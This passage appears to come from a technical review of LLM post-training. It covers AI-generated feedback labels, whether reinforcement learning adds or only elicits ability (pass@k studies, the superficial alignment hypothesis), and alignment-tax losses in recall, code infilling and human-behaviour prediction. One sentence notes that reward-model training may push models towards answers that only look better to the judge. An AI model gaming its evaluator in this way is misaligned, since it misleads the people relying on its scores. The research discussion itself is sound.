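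*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work that attributes many of the gains from AI feedback to knowledge passed on from a stronger model. That can't be the whole explanation for Lee's results, since a labeler the same size as the model being trained still produced a 68% win rate. In the dialogue test with direct scores, the labeler was the same model that training started from. These results fit the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

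People still influenced the AI labels. The models that produced them had been instruction-tuned, and Lee and colleagues chose the prompts whose labels agreed best with human choices.

AI feedback did less well on a broader mixture of tasks. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to rank answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. People preferred the model's answers more often after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The researchers attributed the higher preference to style and the lower satisfaction to mistakes. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall amounts to 11 answers, and the study had no model trained with human feedback for comparison.

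Their check of the labels is more informative. For each kind of task, they compared ChatGPT's choices with people's on a sample of 500 pairs:

| Kind of task | ChatGPT alone | With a check against the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | no check |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | no check |

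Choosing at random would give 50%. ChatGPT was a decent judge of open questions but useless on multiple choice, where it favored detailed and attractive answers over correct ones. After the researchers added the check, along with some training on harmful requests, satisfaction was 2.08 points above its starting level, a gain of five answers out of 240. Feedback that is good enough for some tasks in a mixture can evidently be misleading for others.

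ChatGPT was a weak judge by later standards. In *TaP* (2025), AI labelers agreed with people about 80% of the time, and in one case 90%, while people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. The AI labelers agreed among themselves more than 90% of the time. Judges that agree so closely may also share mistakes, and collecting more of their labels won't cancel those out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as a biased substitute for human ones and uses a set of human labels to correct them, which worked better than mixing the two kinds.

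Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer even when there are no human labelers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers by written principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such principles are specific enough to contain some of their designers' preferences. The few people who write the principles then have the influence that OpenAI's forty labelers had through their rankings.

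## Whether the training adds ability or makes it easier to reach

Whether the feedback comes from people or from an AI, the best possible result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. That suggests the training adds no new ability. But real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and "new ability" is ambiguous, because an assistant can go beyond its base model in three senses:

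- It can beat the base model's usual answers, the single replies that the base model gives to a bare request.
- It can beat the base model's prompted answers, the best that someone can get from it with well-chosen instructions and examples.
- It can give answers outside the base model's reach, meaning answers that wouldn't turn up even in a large number of samples.

InstructGPT explained a short piece of code better than GPT-3 did in its published reply, but GPT-3 could already answer the question and did so in about half of its attempts. Whether a base model can produce an answer at all, even rarely, matters most to someone deciding whether to publish its weights, because a determined user can sample thousands of times.

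Reach depends on the number of attempts. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance of success per attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

This table shows no clear boundary between answers a model can and cannot produce. With enough attempts it can produce almost any answer, so a claim that training added an ability means little without the number of attempts.

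### What a win rate can show

A win rate compares one answer from each model. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 without a few-shot prefix shows that it beats GPT-3's usual answers, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with the prefix is some evidence that it also beats GPT-3's prompted answers. Neither figure shows whether GPT-3 could already give answers as good as InstructGPT's, because raters didn't see the other answers GPT-3 might have given.

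Best-of-n sampling can produce a high win rate without adding any ability. If a judge picks the best of six answers from a base model and compares it with a seventh from the same model, the chosen answer wins 6/7 of the time, or 86%, because each of the seven is equally likely to be the best. That is slightly above InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3. For n samples the win rate is n/(n + 1), so three samples give 75%, close to InstructGPT's 73% against the supervised model.

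The chosen answers also stay close to the base model's distribution. Picking the best of six makes any answer at most six times as likely as it was under the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved an upper limit on the KL divergence, which for six samples is ln 6 − 5/6 ≈ 0.96 nats. Earlier papers had treated that limit as the exact value.

The arithmetic assumes that the judge who picks the best of the six also decides the final comparison, ranks all answers consistently and never finds two equally good. Ties can change the result a lot. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and one is better than the other. At least one of six samples is the better answer 98% of the time, but the seventh answer, which the pick is compared with, is often identical to it. If ties count as half a win, the win rate is 74% instead of 86%.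 The KL divergence is about 0.61 nats, and it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples the judge sees.

An inconsistent judge has a similar effect. Suppose the selection is perfect but the final judge picks the better answer only 84% of the time, which is one way to interpret the agreement rate among OpenAI's labelers. The best of six samples then wins 74% of comparisons again.

More seriously, a ranking doesn't measure quality. If GPT-3 ignored the request in all six answers, the best of them would still beat a seventh answer 86% of the time. So the example shows that InstructGPT could reach its win rate without new ability, but not that it has none. Testing that would require comparing InstructGPT's answers with the best of many from GPT-3. Kirk's best-of-16 test was similar, but it sampled from a supervised model.

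### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

The best-known claim that post-training adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. *LIMA* therefore used 1,000 prompts and answers, mostly taken from question-and-answer forums or written by hand. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Researchers often cite the results with the URIAL prompt as further support for the hypothesis.

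Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that tests of chat style can't settle the question, because chat answers mostly need cosmetic changes. They instead measured accuracy as they fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy and D is the number of examples. With b = 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy.

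GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with more data.

Their most striking result compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on the LIMA examples and one on 1,000 examples of the task itself:

| Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
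|---|---|---|
| Word problems, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Word problems, comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

GPT-4o judged the comparisons. On word problems, it nearly always preferred the model that answered correctly about a third as often as the other model, presumably because the less accurate model wrote like a chatbot. A model can evidently have a high win rate despite being less able, at least when the judge is a language model that doesn't check the calculations.

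These results count strongly against the idea that a few examples are enough. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning created the ability to reason, because accuracy here is based on one answer per question. A base model that could already solve a problem one time in twenty would also become steadily more accurate as training made that solution more common.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested knowledge separately, with questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ends, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Before any training on these events, the base model scored 8 on the direct questions and a version trained on multi-step questions scored 32. That training contained no newer facts, so the gain must have come from better use of what the model already had, or from better guessing. When the researchers then supplied the events, post-trained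 models learned and used them more effectively than base models did. Supervised training can therefore add knowledge, which is consistent with the words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also thinks the hypothesis is wrong. In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert points out that a base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert doesn't consider that superficial but, as the title shows, still sees post-training as elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has.

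The two views are compatible, because an ability can be latent in a base model and still take a great deal of training to bring out. Much of the dispute is about the word "superficial", which implies that little training is needed without specifying how little.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring that amount in bits. For a task T and a model with parameters θ, they define the complexity of reaching a score δ as

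C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : P, using the model θ, scores at least δ on T },

where P is a computer program and len(P) is its length. The program might contain a prompt, a few training examples with the code to train on them, or a set of changes to the model's parameters. C(T_δ), without the θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with no model to help it. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

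Some of the programs are very short. The unmodified pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. On translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4.

The programs can be this short partly because of how the researchers measure length. They don't count Python's libraries, which they treat as part of the machine, and they compress any examples with the language model. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, or one bit if p is 50%. For the methods that produce short programs, the script alone takes between 2,832 and 3,704 bits. That leaves at most about 190 bytes in the 72.2% program for all the information it gives Olmo about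 word problems.

Post-training greatly shortens the program needed to score well on GSM8K. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, 67.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to level off at 58.4%. After post-training, program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The length needed therefore fell by a factor of about 500 for Olmo 3 and 5 million for SmolLM3.

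SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program the researchers tried with the pretrained model came close to the higher score, so the gain looks like new ability. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and for the study's instruction-following test, which could explain part of the effect. The pretrained checkpoints also seem to come from before a middle stage of training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, so some of the gain may come from that stage rather than from post-training.

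All these lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program and a shorter one might exist for any of these scores. The definition also sets no threshold for "superficial". In reply to Raghavendra, Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and score. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one ordinary image, and their larger programs hardly improved on that. A little information is enough for most of the score, but the last few points may need much more.

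Another reason a short program doesn't prove that the ability was already there is that program length ignores computing time. The rules of Go fit on a page and the code for learning by self-play isn't very long, yet AlphaZero started from random play and became better than any human. Measured by program length, superhuman Go is a fairly simple task, although AlphaZero had no such ability at the start. A short program could likewise contain training that builds a new ability instead of uncovering an existing one. This objection is weak for the 545-byte program, which has room for very few examples, but it matters for reinforcement learning, where training on a simple reward can involve a huge amount of computation.

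### Problems solved in many attempts

Most direct tests of new ability use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check thousands of answers to a mathematics problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

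Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a one in ten chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training makes it solve five of the problems every time and the other five never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest solved problems, where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where guessing almost never works, showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests were already assistants.

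Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, they computed the probability that the base model assigned to each token of 16 such solutions. The solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the rest of the findings. They conclude that current training of this kind stays within the base model's limits. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

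The reason plain reinforcement learning gets stuck is easy to see in the formula for group-based methods. The computer samples G answers to a problem and gives answer i an advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + ε),

where r_i is its reward, r̄ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the answer. If every answer is wrong, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight end this way.

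Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this by using a small number of a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they find problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on solutions to about 20 of them, and then apply reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. At least three of the five starting models were already post-trained, and much of the gain may come from the teacher, as in Yue's test with a stronger model's solutions.

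In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) also report pushing a model with only 0.5 billion parameters past its limits. They gave it several solutions per problem, some from a much larger model, and its accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose 3.76-fold on average. But these main results are for single attempts, so they mostly reflect how the model usually answers.

#### What the averages hide

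A model can start solving new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The model came to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model had solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

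Part of such a gain could be luck. A model that solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the untrained model would also "gain" some problems on a second run. Studies of new ability need that second run as a control.

The losses also matter because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out, problems with rare correct answers are the ones where repeated attempts are worthwhile. The paper recommends that researchers report which problems a model no longer solves after training, and that training methods treat keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals.

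Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to test whether trained models can solve problems that their base models failed to solve. From 53,682 high-school competition problems, they selected 181 that at least one model in a large set failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Every base model, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters, failed the same 41. Stronger models had confirmed the reference answers, so the problems are solvable. Each trained model is tested on the problems its base model failed, and any solution counts as an expansion of what the model can solve.

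Several well-known models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of these problems. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to training data that probably resembled the test. The test's design also leaves out problems that a model could solve before training but not after.

#### Agents that search

Sampling more answers can't supply missing information, so reinforcement learning might add more to a model that uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a model that can search a small collection of paragraphs. They extended pass@k to pass@(k, T), where T is the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director requires finding the director first, and no number of attempts with a single search will complete both steps.

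They trained the same model in two ways on the same 200 problems, with reinforcement learning and with supervised training on expert searches. Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems per category, with up to five rounds of searching:

| Kind of problem | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
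| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model did about as well as the original with few attempts and pulled ahead as the number grew. This is the opposite of Yue's pattern, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities.

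The numbers are too small to support much of that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics row shows how much noise there is, since six problems switched between solved and unsolved even though the training contained no mathematics. The contrast with supervised training is more convincing. On dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the supervised model missed, and missed only one that the supervised model solved.

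The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also an assistant. By the researchers' own account, training shifted it towards existing strategies that more often led to a right answer. It therefore seems more likely that training made an existing ability reliable than that it created a new one.

#### A small result and the state of the dispute

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports a result that fits the view that training makes existing ability easier to reach. On a test of 30 mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original model had failed.

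One problem out of 30 is no evidence of a decline. The ten unsolved problems are a bit more informative, but if training had made one in ten such problems solvable, a sample of ten would still include no solvable ones 35% of the time. Verma calls the result decisive for this setup, where it was reason enough to cancel a longer training run. Verma leaves open whether much longer training on more varied tasks would do better.

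The main uncertainty is whether longer training keeps adding ability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a project called ProRL, which reported that ability kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. The survey concludes that how far ability can expand depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

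The answer may also depend on model size. In *LUMOS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 74% of unseen word problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 18% after supervised training. The advantage narrowed considerably at 32 billion parameters. *LUMOS* suggests that reinforcement learning adds ability in small models and mostly makes sampling more efficient in larger ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed models' final choice of output but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

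For ordinary training runs on mathematics, the evidence favors Yue's side. Most of the gain comes from the model more often giving answers it could already produce, and some rare answers disappear. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't add ability. Models do seem to become able to solve some individual problems they couldn't solve before, and a few solutions from a teacher can considerably expand the range of problems a model can solve. Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

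### From checkable rewards to human feedback

Some of this should carry over to the kind of reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT, in which the model also learns from its own sampled answers. The KL penalty may further narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue's experiments, adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot.

Human feedback provides a different kind of reward, though. A program that checks mathematics gives eight wrong answers the same score, while a reward model trained on human rankings nearly always scores some of them higher than others. Training therefore nearly always has differences in score to learn from, and a model could improve step by step towards an answer that it would hardly ever have given at the start. This might let human feedback add ability where a pass-or-fail reward can't. It might equally lead the model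 towards answers that only look better, as in Wen's experiments.

Pass@k is also hard to apply to tasks without checkable answers. No program can confirm that one of 256 short stories is correct. A judge could pick a favorite, but more samples also give the model more chances to produce something that fools the judge. Even in mathematics, picking the right one of 256 attempts takes up to 8 bits of information per problem. The checker supplies that information during evaluation, but an ordinary user would have to supply it themselves.

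The most relevant evidence comes from chat models trained with human feedback. In an experiment described in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, researchers trained only the last layer of Llama 2 base models to imitate Meta's official assistants. This layer turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. On average, training it reproduced 58% of the assistants' gain over the base models on word problems and 78% of their gain in truthful answers.

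A problem about the total cost of some pastries gives an example of what was missing. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it set out the steps like an assistant and got every intermediate cost right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The official assistant got the correct total, 694.

The researchers define "deep knowledge" as the part that the last layer can't reproduce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree with that definition because they see no reason to confine superficial knowledge to one layer. They found that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate. The experiment shows that assistant training changes more than the choice of words, but the base model might still have reached 694 in other samples.

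Human rankings contain little information. OpenAI's labelers ranked at most nine answers at once, and a strict ranking of nine is one of 362,880 possible orders, which is at most 18.5 bits. The rankings for all 33,000 or so prompts therefore contain at most about 77 kilobytes, half the size of the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. That is far too little to teach a model many facts, but plenty to identify which of its possible answers people want. AlphaZero showed that even a very simple signal can build skill if training runs long enough, though InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was short compared with GPT-3's pretraining.

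If assistant training does add ability, that ability more likely comes from the written answers than from the rankings. A written answer can contain a fact or method that the model would never have produced. In these experiments, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is the clearest case of a model gaining abilities beyond those of its base model. Recent assistants such as Olmo 3 Instruct learn from far more written answers than InstructGPT did, and stronger models wrote many of them, so these assistants are more likely to have gained abilities that their base models lacked.

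## Where assistants do worse than their base models

Post-training can also make a model worse at things its base model did well. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance on tasks people may care about an "alignment tax", a term slightly older than InstructGPT. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, measures the tax using a prompt instead of further training. The researchers put a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before Python problems. Small models wrote worse code with this prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Since the small models' parameters hadn't changed, the prompt must have made their programming ability harder to use without erasing it.

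A drop in score after training can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test:

| What may have happened | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost the ability | Give the assistant the base model's best prompt and many attempts, then retrain it briefly on the task | It still fails, and relearns the task slowly |
| The ability became harder to reach | Change the prompt, the answer format or the number of attempts | The gap shrinks or disappears |
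| The model's goal changed | Compare what the test rewards with what post-training rewarded, then train on the test's own goal | The two rewards conflict, and the new training closes the gap |

None of the studies below measured how fast an assistant relearns an ability it seems to have lost, so none can show that the ability is gone.

### InstructGPT's losses on reading questions

InstructGPT's published scores on public datasets look mild because they come from the version that OpenAI had already repaired. On SQuAD v2, where the model answers questions about a passage, the 175-billion-parameter models had these F1 scores:

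| Model | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.7 | 65.9 |
| After reinforcement learning without pretraining text | 43.7 | 52.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 59.9 | 69.9 |

Plain reinforcement learning lowered the score by about 20 points. Adding examples to the prompt recovered only three of those points, so unfamiliarity with the answer format explains little of the loss. InstructGPT's smaller deficit disappeared with examples, which suggests that mixing pretraining text into its training preserved the ability and left only a difference in format.

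A stronger KL penalty didn't replace the need for pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the losses remained and the reward dropped a lot. The penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it probably does little to protect behavior on other kinds of text. Training for twice as long also pushed the small model's scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed in.

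Anthropic found a different pattern in its own models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "severe" drops in performance for small models after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on language tests without examples in the prompt, and equally well on tests with them. This is what one would expect if training had made the larger models' existing abilities easier to use without damaging any that these tests measured.

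### Recalling facts

Some of the strongest recent evidence that assistants can do worse than their base models comes from factual recall. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry in a competition to fill in a database from a language model's memory, without web search or fine-tuning. The model had to supply facts such as the area of a lake, a country's neighbors or the city where someone died, and to return nothing if there was no answer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an average F1 of 0.684 as a base model and 0.568 as an assistant.

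Those two results differ in more than post-training. The base model completed sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is" after several finished examples. The assistant answered questions in its chat format, and a different program chose among its answers. When Khalil and Mourad ran both versions in the same system and changed only the weights, the assistant did worse by 0.085, about three-quarters of the original gap.

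They also ran a smaller test on four pairs of models. It asked for 100 areas, 8 to 12 times each, and counted an area as known if the most frequent answer was within 5% of the true figure:

| Model | Base, completing a sentence | Assistant, completing a sentence | Assistant, chat | Right in at least one sample, base → chat | Loss in the full competition from changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
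| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% | 95% → 69% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% | 84% → 47% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 90% → 87% | 0.016 |

The two Gemma 3 assistants did badly in both formats, so the chat format doesn't explain their poor results. The test can't establish Khalil and Mourad's conclusion that the 27-billion-parameter assistant forgot facts it had learned. An assistant that gives the right area in 5% of its attempts would still miss it in all 12 attempts 54% of the time. Assistants also tend to repeat themselves, which makes a rare answer less likely to appear.

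Post-training doesn't have to cause a loss like Gemma 3's, since Gemma 2 27B is the same size and lost nothing in the full competition. Its 8-point loss on areas could easily be chance with 100 questions. The loss also depends on the type of fact, and seems largest for exact figures about obscure places. In the original comparison, the assistant trailed by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on the seating capacity of venues, but by only 0.012 on countries' borders.

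Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for losses of this kind across 12 benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and training. They compared answers question by question, because gains can cancel out losses in an average. For example, a model could score 70% both before and after training even though 15% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right.

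Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, which a model may well miss the next time. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the share of questions that guessing alone should turn from right to wrong,

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. In the invented example, with four options, this comes to 0.3 / 3 × 0.3, or 3%, so the model has forgotten 12% of the answers.

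By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Larger models forgot less. Some of the measured forgetting had little to do with knowledge. For example, certain models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, which made the answers hard to extract. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact may count as forgotten when the model merely fails to produce it.

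Reasoning training seems to make some facts easier for models to recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models from the same families. On questions about medical codes, the assistant DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. The researchers then prompted both models to work through the coding system in steps, from the chapter to the range of codes to the individual procedure. The assistant's score rose to 71.7% and the reasoning model's only to 79.2%, so the assistant had evidently stored many of the codes it first got wrong.

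Released models differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts that it couldn't recall, then tested it on unrelated, well-known facts that it had missed in three earlier attempts. It recalled 10.1% of them after reinforcement learning and about 1% after supervised training on the same data. Neither comparison involved a base model, so the gains don't show that reasoning training makes up for losses from earlier post-training. The gains may also depend on the type of fact. In Khalil and Mourad's test on areas, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did no better than the ordinary assistant, perhaps because recalling the size of a lake doesn't involve working through a hierarchy.

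### Filling a gap in code

A code editor can suggest what belongs at the cursor based on the code before and after it, which programmers call infilling. Many code models are trained to do this during pretraining, on files with a piece cut out and special markers around the gap. Chat assistants are mostly trained to write complete answers to requests in words.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairs of base models and assistants from two families. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in four of these pairs. In the many-language test, the model fills 17,720 gaps in Python, C++, Java and C# programs. In the completion test, it writes a whole missing method from a description in the code.

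| Model | Infilling, many languages | Infilling, single Python lines | Completion from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

All four assistants were worse than their base models at infilling and better at following a description. Much of the DeepSeek assistants' sharp drop in infilling probably comes from a failure to stop writing code rather than a lost ability. The researchers read 50 failed answers from each of the smaller DeepSeek models on the many-language test. Unneeded code accounted for 10% of the base model's failures and 58% of the assistant's.

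The assistant failed on 76% of the problems, so unneeded code would account for about 44 percentage points. If cutting off that code had fixed every one of those answers, the assistant would have scored about 68%, above its base model's 60%. That is an upper limit, because some of those answers were surely wrong in other ways too, and it is based on a small sample. Still, an editor that trimmed suggestions well might recover a good part of the loss.

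The size of the loss also depends on the training. When the researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves on two public instruction datasets, its average infilling score fell only from 66.1 to 64.6 by the later stage. Scores on individual tests rose and fell along the way.

### Predicting what people do

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in psychology experiments. A good stand-in has to make the same mistakes people make, but developers train assistants to avoid mistakes.

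*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. The model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to each response the participant might give. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual response, so lower is better.

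An invented example shows how this score punishes an assistant. Suppose 70% of people fall for a trick question and 30% get it right:

| Model's prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| 70% wrong answer, 30% right answer | 0.61 |
| 99% wrong answer, 1% right answer | 1.39 |
| 1% wrong answer, 99% right answer | 3.23 |

The model that is nearly sure of the right answer does worst, because most people don't give it.

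Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period.

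Overconfidence, shown in the middle row of the table, can't be the only reason post-trained models predict people's choices less well than their base models. If it were, their most probable response would still match people's choices as often as before, and Binz and colleagues found that it didn't. The gap was largest in language experiments and in reasoning tasks, where people rely on shortcuts that reasoning training tends to remove.

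A change in the goal of training is the explanation that best fits these results. The researchers also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations. Further training can evidently improve this skill when its goal is to match human behavior. Prompting was less successful, since telling a model a participant's age, education and similar details changed its predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

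This also supports the most common reply to findings of an alignment tax, which is that the tests measure something assistants aren't meant to do. Someone who asks an assistant a trick question wants the right answer. But this reply doesn't help a researcher who uses an assistant to simulate survey respondents. Binz and colleagues note that most earlier studies of this kind used post-trained models.

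### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 70% of the answers that it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

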